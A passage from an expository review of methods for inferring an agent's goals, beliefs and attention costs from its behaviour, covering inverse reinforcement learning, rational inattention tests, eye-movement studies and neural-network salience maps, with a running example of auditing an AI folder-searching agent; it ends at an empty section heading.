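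They then simulated a hospital that secretly favoured one of two tests for the same disease, and compared 300 of its episodes with 1,000 from other hospitals that had no preference. The method inferred a lower cost weight for the favoured test at the first hospital and roughly equal weights for the two tests at the others. Investigators could use this method to look for prescription bias in real hospitals.

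These results come from simulated agents, and Jarrett and van der Schaar gave the observer the accuracy of each test, the risk of complications and the doctor's starting belief about each patient. Inferring goals would be harder in real hospitals. For example, if the first hospital had a better machine for its favourite test, and the observer used the average accuracy of such machines, the observer could mistake a sensible choice for a bias. The model also treats the errors of repeated tests as independent, which Jarrett and van der Schaar acknowledge is not always true.

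In another simulation, the doctor looked only one step ahead and used different decision thresholds for two diseases, but the observer assumed it planned optimally. The method inferred that the doctor gave more weight to accuracy on one disease than on the other. Jarrett and van der Schaar call such inferred weights "effective" preferences. They want to describe the preferences a doctor appears to act on, whatever process produces the behaviour, so that they can compare doctors on one scale.

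That aim is reasonable for auditing hospitals but less useful for finding out what a particular agent wants. Here, the unequal weights translated the doctor's thresholds into the terms of a model the doctor didn't follow. Jarrett and van der Schaar also warn that the translation fails when the doctor's behavior differs too much from the model, as it would if the doctor chose tests at random.

Short-sighted searchers are common, too. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) reviews studies in which children and adults searched greedily, considered only a few hypotheses at a time and preferred questions whose answers were easy to interpret. Jarrett and van der Schaar expect their method to identify one-step-ahead planning if the observer includes it among the possible strategies, but the method can't identify a strategy that the observer has left out.

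### When looking resembles liking

An observer who leaves out the agent's beliefs can make a worse mistake. Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023) demonstrate this in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*. Their agent is in a dark room with a light on one side. It has to reach a target away from the light, but it is unsure of its own position. Its typical error is 0.2 times its horizontal distance from the light, so five units away it is off by about one unit. The agent does best to walk towards the light to find out its own position, and then head for the target.

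Someone watching could explain the detour by supposing that the agent needs the light to find its position, or that it likes being near the light. Straub and colleagues gave each explanation its own parameter, one for how quickly perception gets worse away from the light and one for how much the agent likes being near it. They then simulated 100 trips by an agent with no such liking.

Their method, which tracks what the agent probably believed at each step, inferred values close to the truth for both parameters. They compared it with a maximum causal entropy method that had no model of the agent's beliefs, which found the right target but attributed the detour to a desire to be in that part of the room. A similar method applied to the folder agent might conclude that the agent values reading "AI policy" for its own sake, when it only wanted to check a rule before starting work.

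Straub and colleagues also tested both methods on four movement tasks. For each task, they simulated 100 agents with different parameters and gave the observer 50 paths per agent.

| Simulated task | Median error with a model of beliefs | Median error without one |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching with an arm | 11% | 93% |
| Walking to a target | 31% | 199% |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 12% | 221% |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 41% | 382% |

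Beliefs account for only part of the difference. The observer saw only the agent's movements, while the older method normally requires the commands that produced them. The errors also include those in estimating how noisy the agent's senses and movements were, which such methods do not usually infer.

The new method represents a belief as a single best estimate with some uncertainty around it, which limits its use for search. It can describe an agent that is unsure exactly where it is standing, but not one that thinks the sales figures are in either "sales" or "miscellaneous", with nothing in between.

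### Inverse rational control

The agent in the dark room was uncertain, but it understood how the room worked. Real agents can also be wrong about how their environment works. *Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) assumes that an agent acts sensibly given its own model of the world, which may be mistaken, and infers that model and the reward together.

Their model is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent gets only noisy evidence about the state. The agent combines this evidence into a belief and acts on that belief. The observer doesn't see the belief, so the method alternates between two steps. It starts with a guess at the agent's rewards and assumptions, and uses that guess to estimate what the agent believed at each moment. It then adjusts the guess to make the agent's actions more probable given those beliefs. Repeating the steps raises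 the likelihood until it reaches a peak, which may not be the highest one.

Wu and colleagues tested this on a simulated animal that looked for food in two boxes. Food appeared in each box and disappeared at random, and the colour of the box was an unreliable hint about whether food was inside. The animal gained 1 point for food, and lost 0.3 for pressing a button to open a box and 0.4 in total for walking from one box to the other. It could also rest between the boxes for a small reward.

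The animal was wrong about how quickly food appeared and disappeared. In the first box, food appeared with a probability of 0.15 per time step and disappeared with a probability of 0.05, but the animal assumed 0.20 and 0.10. It made similar mistakes about the second box and thought the colours were more informative than they were. The observer knew how the task worked and saw the colours, actions and rewards over 5,000 time steps. It had to infer the animal's assumptions and the penalty each action carried for the animal.

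The estimates came close to the true values, and the estimated beliefs about the boxes correlated strongly with the animal's actual beliefs. When Wu and colleagues simulated a second animal with the inferred parameters, it chose each action about as often as the original and waited about as long between button presses.

In that experiment, the observer saw the same colours as the animal. This is realistic for a software agent with a complete log, but an observer of a real animal can't see what the animal senses. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to private observations. In its test, a simulated agent saw a target flash briefly and had to steer to where the target had been. The agent could judge its speed from the movement of the ground but had no landmarks.

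Solving this problem separately for each set of assumptions would take too long, so Kwon and colleagues trained one neural network to act well under any set, with the assumptions as an extra input. The observer could then try out many possible agents quickly, while averaging over what each might have seen. With 500 paths of about 5 to 15 steps each, the inferred parameters closely matched the true ones, but fewer paths gave less accurate results. Kwon and colleagues didn't compare their method with another because they knew of no other for this kind of problem.

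*Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) presents inverse rational control as a way to interpret both behaviour and brain activity. In a talk summary, Pitkow describes trying this on an artificial neural network that had learned to forage. The researchers inferred the network's beliefs from its behaviour, then found activity inside the network that corresponded to them. This match is a partial check on the inference, because beliefs that existed only in the observer's model would be less likely to correspond to anything inside the agent.

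Inverse rational control still assumes that the agent reasons correctly from its mistaken assumptions. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) relaxes this too, by separating how an agent turns observations into beliefs from how it turns beliefs into actions, and allowing errors in both. This describes people better, but it gives the observer another possible explanation for every odd choice.

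### When a belief can stand in for a preference

When an observer has to infer more things, one error can more easily hide another. In the food experiment, the inferred animal expected food to appear more often and disappear less often than the real one did. That alone should have made it press the button to open the boxes more often, but the method also inferred a higher cost for pressing, which brought the number of presses back down. Wu and colleagues expect more data to reduce these errors.

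Sometimes more data would make no difference. *Learning vs. minding* gives an example from the study of movement. A person tries to keep something at zero, and without any push it changes at a rate of *a* times its current value *x*. The person has learned only a proportion ε of this rule and so believes that the rate is εa. They put a weight *q* on error and a weight *r* on effort. The best push, given what they believe, is −K times *x*, where:

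K = (εa + √(ε²a² + b²q/r)) / b

Here *b* is how strongly a push affects the thing being controlled. If *a* = −1 and *b* = 1, someone who has learned the rule fully (ε = 1) and weights error three times as heavily as effort has K = −1 + √4 = 1. Someone who has learned half of it (ε = 0.5) and weights error twice as heavily as effort has K = −0.5 + √2.25 = 1. They push equally hard in every situation, so an observer who watched them do this task forever could not tell which one was better informed and which one minded errors less.

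To infer more, the observer needs to know one side of the trade-off already. Levine describes a theorem showing that an observer who knows the agent's goal can recover a competent agent's model of the world from its behaviour. The recovered model becomes more accurate as the agent handles goals with more steps. For a goal made of *n* sub-goals in a row, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, even for agents that usually fail.

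*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) suggests using tasks with known rewards to learn how an agent turns rewards into behaviour before inferring an unknown reward. It describes earlier studies that used such tasks to estimate how consistently people choose and what they believe about how the world works. A company could try this with the folder agent by giving it several routine tasks and recording which folder it opens first for each. The results would show where the agent expects to find things, provided it was really trying to do the tasks.

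*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines what an observer can predict about an agent in a new situation without knowing which model of the world the agent has. It considers what the agent might do under any of the models that fit its past behaviour. For a company worried about its agent, this may be more useful than trying to identify the exact model. The company can let the agent open "personnel" without knowing exactly what the agent believes, if every model that fits its past behaviour leads to acceptable behaviour there.

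### Recent attempts to infer goals and beliefs together

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods from economics and machine learning, refers readers to cognitive science for models of agents that plan using beliefs that may be false. Several newer systems build on that work. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) infers an agent's goal together with its beliefs about where things are. It keeps separate probabilities for where each object might be, starting with every location possible and updating them as events unfold. This representation would suit an agent that searches folders, since it can express the belief that a file is in one of two separate places.

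In the older methods, a person has to decide which goals, beliefs and observations to include in the model. *AutoToM* (2025) automates this step by building a model for each question about an agent's mind. Like those methods, it assumes that the agent acts rationally within the model, so it can still mistake a short-sighted agent for one with a different goal.

*MA-UITD* (2026) infers a separate reward for each of several interacting agents. It estimates their beliefs first and then infers rewards with those beliefs held fixed, so mistakes about beliefs can carry over into the inferred rewards. It leaves joint inference for future work. The paper also warns that recorded behaviour gives little evidence about rewards in situations the agents never encountered, where the estimates depend mostly on assumptions built into the method. Similarly, if an agent never opened a folder, an observer has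 little evidence of how much the agent values its contents.

Most of these methods also assume something about the agent's cost of observing, such as a cost per test. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) estimates that cost along with the agent's utility, and produces a set of utilities and costs that fit the choices equally well.

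## Can what an agent wants be separated from what attention costs it?

An agent that doesn't open the "personnel" folder may have no interest in it, or may be interested but find that reading it takes too much time, money or space in its context window. An observer who doesn't know what each folder takes to read can't distinguish a weak interest in a folder that is easy to read from a strong interest in one that is hard to read. Caplin (2016) notes in *Measuring and Modeling Attention* that ordinary choice data mix up what people want with what they perceive.

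The economist Christopher Sims pioneered a way to model this, called rational inattention. The agent decides how much to learn by weighing better decisions against the cost of attention. Unlike the agent with two gauges, which could only take a reading or skip it, this agent can choose any level of accuracy, but greater accuracy requires more attention.

### Right 80% of the time

Suppose an agent has to say which of two equally likely things is true. A correct answer is worth *u* and a wrong one nothing. The agent can study the question as closely as it likes, at a cost of *k* per unit of information. If it ends up being right with probability *p*, the amount of information it has gathered, on the standard measure devised by Claude Shannon, is:

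I(p) = ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is zero for a pure guess and about 0.69 for certainty. The agent chooses the *p* that makes u × p − k × I(p) as large as possible. At that point a little more accuracy is worth exactly what it costs, so u = k ln(p/(1 − p)), which rearranges to:

p = exp(u/k) / (1 + exp(u/k))

This is softmax choice with the cost of attention, *k*, as the temperature. An observer who estimates a temperature from an agent's mistakes may therefore be measuring that cost.

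An agent that is right 80% of the time has odds of four to one, so u/k = ln 4, or about 1.39. This fits both an agent with u = 1 and k = 0.72 and an agent with u = 2 and k = 1.44, and the two would look identical however many times they answered the question. The first agent stops at 80% because becoming certain would gain it another 0.2 but add 0.36 to its attention cost.

The observer can make progress by changing the stakes. Suppose it adds a bonus worth 1 to the agent for each correct answer:

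| Value of a correct answer | Cost of attention | Accuracy now | Accuracy with a bonus of 1 | Accuracy with the value doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| 2 | 1.44 | 80% | 89% | 94% |

The bonus doubles the stakes for the first agent but raises them by only half for the second. If accuracy rises to 89%, the odds of a correct answer have risen from 4:1 to 8:1. The cost *k* is the bonus divided by the change in the logarithm of the odds, so *k* is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, and *u* must be 2. Doubling the value of a correct answer would not have helped the observer tell the agents apart, because it doubles *u/k* for both.

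The agent has to care about the bonus, and the observer has to know how much. The observer also needs a lot of answers, because over 100 questions luck alone typically moves the success rate by two or three percentage points, and the two agents are only five points apart.

### Two conditions that work for any cost

The calculation also depends on Shannon's measure being the right one. An agent might instead incur a fixed cost for each file, or find some facts much harder to learn than others. Economists have therefore looked for tests that don't assume a particular form of cost.

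To run these tests, an observer needs to know how often each state of the world occurs and how often the agent takes each action in each state. The observer must know the true state, which the agent was unsure of, but doesn't have to see what the agent looked at, since the pattern of the agent's mistakes shows what it learned.

One condition, "no improving action switches", comes from Caplin and Martin (2011), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*. For every action *a* the agent takes and every alternative *b*:

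Σ P(x | a) × [u(x, a) − u(x, b)] ≥ 0

The sum is over the states *x*, and P(x | a) is how often the state was *x* when the agent chose *a*. The agent must not be able to do better by choosing *b* every time it chose *a*. For a simple task in which the agent matches its action to one of two states, *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025) reduces this to requiring that the agent take each action at least as often when that action is right as when it is wrong.

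Caplin and Martin give an example of choices that violate the condition. Two options hide two prizes, and the first prize is behind the left option in 80% of rounds. The agent picks left half the time, wherever the prizes are. When it picks left, it usually gets the first prize, so it must like that prize at least as much as the second. When it picks right, it usually gets the second prize, so it must like that one at least as much as the first. Both can be true only if the agent is indifferent between the prizes. Caplin and Martin rule out complete indifference for the same reason that Ng and Russell ruled out a reward of zero everywhere. In Caplin and Martin's experiments, people made many mistakes but never violated the condition.

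Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, extended the approach to agents that choose how much to learn. Their additional condition, "no improving attention cycles", compares decision problems. Let V(i, j) be the best expected payoff the agent could get in problem *i* using the information it gathered for problem *j*. For two problems, the condition is:

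V(1, 1) + V(2, 2) ≥ V(1, 2) + V(2, 1)

With more problems, the agent must not be able to raise its total expected payoff by passing its information around any cycle of them. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 in one problem and 2 in another, and the agent is right 80% of the time in the first and 70% in the second. Its expected payoffs add up to 0.8 + 1.4 = 2.2. Swapping its levels of attention would have raised the total to 0.7 + 1.6 = 2.3, so the agent fails this condition. The cost of attention can't explain the failure, because the swap would have left the total cost unchanged.

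This is why any agent that weighs payoffs against attention costs must meet the condition on attention cycles. It must also meet the condition on action switches, because if *a* was the best action each time the agent chose it, *a* was also best on average across those occasions, even though the evidence may have differed.

Conversely, if some utility function satisfies both conditions, the observer can construct an agent that would have produced the data. This agent learns only what its actions reveal. The condition on attention cycles guarantees that the observer can assign attention costs under which the agent would choose exactly the information it used in each problem. Any information the agent never used gets an infinite cost. The two conditions are therefore necessary and sufficient for some utility function and some attention cost to fit the data.

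Those infinite costs are also a weakness. *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) describes this kind of test as one of relative optimality, because the test compares each way of paying attention only with the others in the data. An agent that overlooked an easy source of information in every problem could still pass.

The test is even weaker when the observer doesn't know how the stakes differ between problems. The agent that was right 80% and 70% of the time failed the test only because the second answer was worth more. An observer who didn't know this could conclude that the agent cared more about the first question.

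### Comments on YouTube

*Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak, 2019) applies both conditions to about 140,000 videos published between 2007 and 2015. It treats each group of users as one agent. It gives the group size as about 3,500 users, but its appendix reports averages from 8 to 4,596, depending on the category and popularity of the videos.

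The state was whether a video had more than 10,000 views after a day. The action was the group's response after two days, which was one of six combinations of comment count (many or few) and balance of likes and dislikes (positive, neutral or negative).

Hoiles and colleagues first used a neural network to sort the videos into four clusters by title and thumbnail, then compared gaming videos with the rest inside each cluster. All four clusters passed when the attention cost could take any form, but only one passed with Shannon's cost. They then compared YouTube's 18 categories two at a time. Of the 153 pairs, 45 passed, and these were all the possible pairs among ten categories that contained 90% of the videos. With Shannon's cost, only two categories passed.

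The other eight categories failed narrowly, so Hoiles and colleagues called commenting in all 18 approximately rational. But they measured each failure relative to the size of the utilities, and on that measure an agent nearly indifferent to everything always comes close to passing. The inequalities they print also allow a completely indifferent agent, though their program probably used a stricter version, given the number of failures.

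They also tested whether the utilities could predict behaviour. For nine categories, they estimated utilities from 80% of the videos, then used them to predict which action would be most closely associated with popular videos, and which with less popular ones, in the other 20%. They predicted the exact action in 5 of 18 cases, and whether there would be many or few comments in 15 (83%). A rule that popular videos get many comments and other videos get few would have been right in 16.

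The test can't support Hoiles and colleagues' conclusion that users prefer to comment on popular videos. They based it on the estimated utilities, which were higher for those videos whatever the group did. But adding the same amount to the utility of every action on a popular video changes neither of the test's conditions, as long as popular videos are equally common in the problems being compared, which the model assumes. A group chooses how to respond to a video but not how popular it already is, so its responses can't show which kind of video it prefers.

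Treating a group as one agent can also produce a value of u/k that describes none of its members. If 60% of the people in a group always know the right answer and 40% guess, the group is right 80% of the time, the same as the agent with u/k = 1.39.

### Neural networks as inattentive agents

Researchers have since applied the same methods to AI systems. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Rationally Inattentive Utility Maximization for Interpretable Deep Image Classification*, tested 200 networks that sort small pictures into ten kinds, such as cats and dogs. The networks satisfied both conditions by a wide margin. A model built from the estimates also predicted, with over 94% accuracy, how well networks would classify pictures under new training settings.

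Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's model gives every network the same attention cost and its own utility, so it separates the two by assumption. The networks had trained for different lengths of time, and one that made more mistakes because it had trained less would appear to want accuracy less. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy acknowledge that many utilities explain the networks' decisions equally well.

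Jain and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, applied the conditions to an agent, built on the language model Llama, that rated texts on six levels of hate speech. From the utilities that satisfied the conditions, they chose the one that did so by the widest margin. It put the highest value on labelling the most toxic texts correctly. The agent may have cared most about those texts, or they may have been the easiest to recognise. Jain and Krishnamurthy warn that their estimate may be far from the true utility. They also had only 200 ratings for 36 combinations of true and assigned level, an average of fewer than six each.

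One argument for the model compares rational inattention to the attention mechanism inside a language model. The comparison is loose because a standard language model does the same amount of computation whether its attention weights are spread out or concentrated, so the weights don't reflect a cost of attention.

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, took a more promising approach by setting the utility themselves, so that they had to infer only the cost of attention. They trained a network to detect pneumonia in 112,120 chest X-rays, of which 1.3% showed the disease. The training objective penalised errors on pneumonia cases more heavily than errors on the others, with a weight of 70%, 90% or 99% on pneumonia.

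The network's scores met the condition on action switches, which in this setting means they should be distorted in a predictable way. With a weight of 99%, a network that estimates a patient's chance of pneumonia at 1.3% does best to report a score of 57%, because understating the risk is penalized so heavily. An observer who didn't know the weights would interpret that score as a strong suspicion of pneumonia.

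Caplin and colleagues then asked whether the network made the best use of a fixed ability to learn. If so, training it with a given weight should have produced the lowest loss as measured with that weight. Instead, networks trained with less weight on pneumonia always did better, even when judged by the heavier weights.

The results did fit a network for which learning is costly. Lowering the weight on pneumonia raises the weight on healthy patients, who are far more common, and the network behaved as if this made more learning worth the cost. Caplin and colleagues call these costs "pseudo-costs" because they need not correspond to computing time or any other real cost. The researchers could attribute the extra losses to the cost of learning only because they had chosen the stakes. An observer who didn't know the stakes could have tried to explain the same errors with a different utility.

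## How well do people's eye movements reveal what they are looking for?

Psychologists who study eye movements can set the goal itself, as well as the stakes that Caplin and colleagues set. They ask someone to find a fork in a picture, record where the person looks, and check whether an observer who has only the recording can tell that the target was a fork. People see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, so they have to move their eyes to search. Each pause on one spot, called a fixation, is an information choice, and a sequence of fixations is called a scanpath.

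### Yarbus and the task-decoding dispute

The best-known experiment of this kind is by the Russian scientist Alfred Yarbus, whose book appeared in English in 1967. He recorded one person's eye movements as they looked at a painting by Ilya Repin in which a man returns unexpectedly from exile. The person viewed it seven times for three minutes each, once freely and six times with an instruction, such as to estimate the people's ages or remember their clothes. *Advancing eye movement analysis through compositional modeling* (Fačevicová, Vymazal and Popelka, 2026) recounts that the scanpaths differed more between these tasks than between seven people who viewed the painting freely. The goal clearly affected where this person looked, but Yarbus didn't test whether anyone could infer the task from a scanpath.

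Greene, Liu and Wolfe (2012) tried to identify people's tasks from their eye movements and failed. Their participants viewed photographs for ten seconds each while memorising the picture, judging which decade it came from, judging how wealthy the people in it were, or judging how well those people knew each other (tasks as listed by Borji, Lennartz and Pomplun, 2015). The researchers gave a classifier (a program that learns to sort examples into groups) summaries of each scanpath, such as the number of fixations, their average length and the share of the picture they covered. The classifier could identify the picture and the viewer more often than chance, but it could not identify the task more often than the 25% expected from guessing. Human judges who saw the scanpaths failed too, and letting participants look for a full minute made little difference.

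Borji and Itti (2014), in *Defending Yarbus*, reanalysed Greene's data with a different classifier and identified the task 34% of the time. They then recorded 21 people viewing 15 scenes under Yarbus's seven instructions, and the classifier was right 24% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Both results are very unlikely to be due to luck, but the classifier was still wrong most of the time. *Predicting an observer's task using multi-fixation pattern analysis* also got a positive result from Greene's data with stronger algorithms.

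Part of the disagreement is therefore about method. Average fixation length leaves out what the person looked at and in what order. Haji-Abolhassani and Clark, whose work Fačevicová and colleagues review, repeated Greene's experiment and used a model of how fixations follow one another to identify the task.

Accuracy also depends on how similar the tasks are. Someone judging people's wealth and someone judging how well those people know each other will both look at the people. Borji, Lennartz and Pomplun contrast Greene's result with another four-task experiment, in which the tasks were easy to distinguish and a classifier was right more than 80% of the time.

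Fačevicová and colleagues have since repeated Yarbus's experiment with 144 people, using the same painting and seven tasks. They measured how long each person looked at seven areas, such as the returning man, the children and the furniture. A simple classifier identified the task 54% of the time from these durations and 52% from the share of time spent on each area. When people had to estimate how long the man had been away, they spent more than half their time looking at him. The classifier often confused remembering people's clothes with estimating their ages, both of which require looking at the same people.

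These figures are much higher than Borji and Itti's, but the test was also easier because it used a single painting, so the classifier could learn which parts of it mattered for each task. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order and tended to spend less time on the last one, so the durations may partly reflect the order of the tasks.

Greene now describes gaze in real-world settings as "profoundly task-driven" (Greene and Hansen, 2026, *Task-Conditioned Gaze Prediction from Language-Based Scene Semantics*). This is compatible with her earlier failure, because a task can have a large effect on where people look even if several other tasks have nearly the same effect.

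### Visual search as inverse reinforcement learning

In *Predicting Goal-directed Attention Control Using Inverse-Reinforcement Learning*, Zelinsky, Chen and colleagues (2020) showed 60 people the same kitchen scenes, each containing a microwave and a clock. Half the people looked for the microwave and half for the clock. About 24% of first eye movements landed on the target. People looking for the microwave tended to look along the counters, while people looking for the clock tended to look higher up the walls. Because the scenes were identical, this difference must have come from the goal.

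In *Predicting Goal-directed Human Attention Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020) extended this to many more objects. To create the COCO-Search18 dataset, they had 10 people search 6,202 images for objects from 18 categories, such as forks, cars and stop signs. Half the images contained the target. The people made about 300,000 fixations. The researchers used roughly 100,000 of these, all from searches where the target was present.

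Their model treats a search as a series of decisions. The state is an estimate of what is where in the picture. It starts from a blurred copy, in which an image-recognition network estimates the location of 134 kinds of object and background. After each fixation, the model updates the estimate:

new estimate = sharp estimate near the fixation + old estimate everywhere else

The model also receives the name of the target. The action is the next fixation.

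To infer the reward, Yang and colleagues train two networks against each other. A policy generates fixations, and a discriminator takes a state and a fixation and estimates the probability D that the fixation came from a person. The reward for a fixation is ln D, which is −0.11 when D is 0.9 and −2.3 when D is 0.1. The policy learns to increase its reward by producing more humanlike fixations, while the discriminator learns to detect the remaining differences.

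The result includes a reward map, which scores every place in the picture as a possible next fixation. In one picture, the map for finding a computer mouse gave a high reward to the laptop, while the map for finding a TV gave more reward to the monitor. In a street scene, a bright stop sign had almost no reward when the target was a car, but the highest reward when the target was the stop sign.

For someone looking for the mouse, the laptop was only a clue to where it might be. But a laptop is also one of the 18 targets, so an observer who saw someone look at the laptop first would have to consider at least two goals.

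The reward measures how human a fixation seems, so the map doesn't directly measure what each look was worth to the searcher. If the policy imitated people perfectly, the discriminator could do no better than give every fixation a 50% chance of being human, and the map would be flat even though the searchers still wanted to find the mouse.

Yang and colleagues tested the model on new images. It scored 0.42 on a measure of how closely two sequences of fixations match. Another person's scanpath on the same image scored 0.49, and a scanpath from a different image scored 0.30. An object detector that looked wherever the target seemed likely to be scored 0.41. The model's advantage over the detector was clearer in how directly it reached the target. The straight-line distance to the target was 83% of the length of the model's scanpath, compared with 86% for people and 69% for the detector.

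### Inferring the target from the fixations

In all these tests, the model was given the target and had to predict the fixations. Later systems do this better. *Unifying Top-down and Bottom-up Scanpath Prediction Using Transformers* (Yang, Mondal and colleagues, 2023) uses a single model for both searching and free viewing, and *Gazeformer* (2023) can predict fixations for kinds of target absent from its training data. But goal inference requires the reverse, working out the target from the fixations.

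A model that predicts where people look when searching for a given target can also be used to infer the target, because it gives the likelihood of the observed fixations for each target, which Bayes' rule requires. But if people look for forks and knives in the same places, even a model that predicts those places very accurately may be little help in inferring which one they are looking for.

Fixations can reveal a target even before the person finds it. *Prediction of Search Targets From Fixations in Open-World Settings* (2015) describes early experiments in which people searching for a pattern looked more often at other patterns that resembled it. With photographs of real scenes, however, the picture itself can give the target away. Nishiyasu and Sato (2024), in *Gaze Scanpath Transformer*, trained a network to name the target in COCO-Search18 from the picture and the scanpath, without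 knowing whether the target was present. They also trained a version that received no information about gaze:

| Information available | Correct target out of 18 |
|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 5% |
| Picture only | 39% |
| Picture and up to 3 fixations | 39% |
| Picture and up to 5 fixations | 45% |
| Picture and up to 7 fixations | 46% |
| Picture and up to 11 fixations | 48% |

Most of the 46% accuracy came from the picture, which acts as a prior. For example, a person looking at a picture of a street is probably not searching for a microwave. Comparing 46% with guessing would therefore greatly overestimate how much the eye movements contributed. The first three fixations added almost nothing, and accuracy improved little after seven, perhaps because many searches had already ended.

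The network also learned patterns that applied only to one kind of search. When Nishiyasu and Sato trained it only on pictures that contained the target and tested it on pictures that didn't, its accuracy was 7%, barely better than guessing.

Two newer systems are more accurate. *Gaze-Language Alignment for Zero-Shot Prediction of Visual Search Targets* (Mondal, Sendhilnathan and colleagues, 2025) presents GLAM, which compares a scanpath with written descriptions of how someone might search for each object. *Gaze-to-text Generation* (Mondal, Samaras and colleagues, 2026) presents Gazette, a language model that takes the picture and the fixations and describes the goal in words.

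| System | Accuracy when the target is present | Accuracy when it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Nishiyasu and Sato's network (2024) | 54% | 39% |
| GLAM (2025) | 78% | 39% |
| Gazette (2026) | 77% | 44% |

The results for pictures containing the target are less impressive than they seem, because most of these searches end with the person looking at the target. A simple system that named whatever the person looked at last was right 62% of the time.

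GLAM's results for incomplete scanpaths support the same conclusion. When the target was present, people needed only about three fixations on average, and Mondal and colleagues found that GLAM required at least 90% of them to identify the right object. By then the person had usually found it. When the target was absent, searches lasted about six fixations, and GLAM's accuracy reached roughly 30% after the first fifth of them, or about one fixation. Its predictions were therefore probably based more on the type of scene than on the person's search.

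GLAM can also identify kinds of target for which it was not trained on any gaze recordings, but its overall accuracy is then 30%, compared with 58% after training on all 18 kinds. The lower figure is more relevant to an observer who has no recorded examples of the goal they are worried about.

One reason for the remaining errors is that people with the same goal look in different ways. The Gazette paper treats a scanpath as the combined result of the picture, the goal and the person's own habits. It is impossible to tell from a single scanpath which parts are due to habit, but comparing several people's scanpaths for the same picture and goal can show what they have in common. The researchers had GPT-4 describe these common patterns and trained Gazette to produce the descriptions as well as the goals. This raised its accuracy from 74% to 77% when the target was present. It made no real difference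 when the target was absent, where people agree less about where to look.

Gazette did much worse on goals more complicated than finding an object. In one test, people looked at a picture to answer a question about it, and Gazette had to infer the question. GPT-4 rated the similarity between Gazette's questions and the real ones at an average of 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10. When people followed a spoken description of an object, such as "black car on right", Gazette's descriptions scored 6.6 on whether they referred to the same object.

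### What carries over to artificial agents

These experimental designs would also work well for the folder agent. A company could give copies of the agent different known goals, show them identical folders and see which choices change, as Zelinsky and colleagues did with people looking for microwaves or clocks. It could also check how often an observer guesses the goal correctly from the folder names alone. If the observer does just as well without the log, the agent's choices give no extra information about its goal.

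Systems trained on people's eye movements don't carry over to AI agents, because they depend on what people have in common. Yang and colleagues found that a model trained on nine people predicted the tenth about as well as a model trained on that person's own scanpaths. The best place to look depends on the target, where such things usually are, and how quickly vision gets worse away from the centre of gaze, all of which are similar for people doing the same search. Two AI agents with the same goal may search a set of files very differently, so patterns learned from one may not apply to the other.

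Researchers also know many human viewing habits that are unrelated to the goal. For example, people tend to look at the centre of a picture. *Non-goal-driven eye movement after visual search task* reports that this tendency is weaker during a search and stronger once the search is over. *Target Features Affect Visual Search, A Study of Eye Fixations* (2022) describes how people in COCO-Search18 also began each search by looking at a dot in the centre. Yang and colleagues therefore left out pictures with the target in the centre, along with pictures of people and animals, which attract attention whatever the goal. Language models have habits too, such as the preference for an option's position that Wang and colleagues had to correct for, but an observer of a new agent has to discover its habits before correcting for them.

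Some patterns in human eye movements may come from the limits of human vision, in which case an artificial agent with similar limits could share them. *Why We Look Where We Look* (2026) describes a vision-language model with sharp vision only near its point of gaze. Its fixations resembled human ones when it chose them to understand a scene as well as possible. But an agent that can load a whole folder in one step has less need to choose what to read, so its log may contain less evidence about its goal.

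## Do salience maps of a neural network show what it is trying to do?

An agent that loads a whole folder in one step leaves no record of which parts mattered. A researcher with access to the agent's network can try to identify those parts with a salience map of what influenced the output. Much of the evidence on whether such maps reveal goals comes from video games, where researchers know the reward and can compare it with what the map seems to show.

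### Measuring influence

Gradients measure the effect of a slight change in the input. They tend to be noisy, so a variant called SmoothGrad averages them over several copies of the input, each with different random noise added.

Blurring or masking changes the input more. The researcher hides a small part of the input, runs the network again and records how much the output changes. This is slower because each part needs its own run.

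Relevance propagation works backwards through the network from the output. It divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed, until it has divided the whole output among the parts of the input.

These methods can disagree even about a simple network. Suppose a network's score for moving a paddle left is 2a + b, where *a* and *b* are the brightness of two pixels. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 3, the score is 5.

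| Method | Influence of pixel *a* | Influence of pixel *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 1 |
| Masking (setting the pixel to zero) | 2 | 3 |
| Relevance propagation | 2 (40%) | 3 (60%) |

The gradient ranks *a* first, because brightening it slightly has twice the effect. The other two methods rank *b* first, because *b* adds more to the current score.

Built-in attention weights are different, because the network itself computes and uses them. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, built an agent for 57 Atari games that can see the screen only through such weights. One part of the agent turns each frame into a grid of cells. Every cell has a key, which describes what is there, and a value, which holds information the agent can use. Another part, which holds the agent's memory, produces four queries. The agent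 compares each query with every key, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and receives only a weighted sum:

answer = Σ (weight of cell × value of cell)

A cell with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing. When Mott and colleagues set every weight below a tenth of the largest one to zero, the agent scored about as well as before in the four games they tried. The weights are still an imperfect guide to the screen, because the network has already mixed information from neighbouring areas and earlier frames into each cell.

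### From influence to goals

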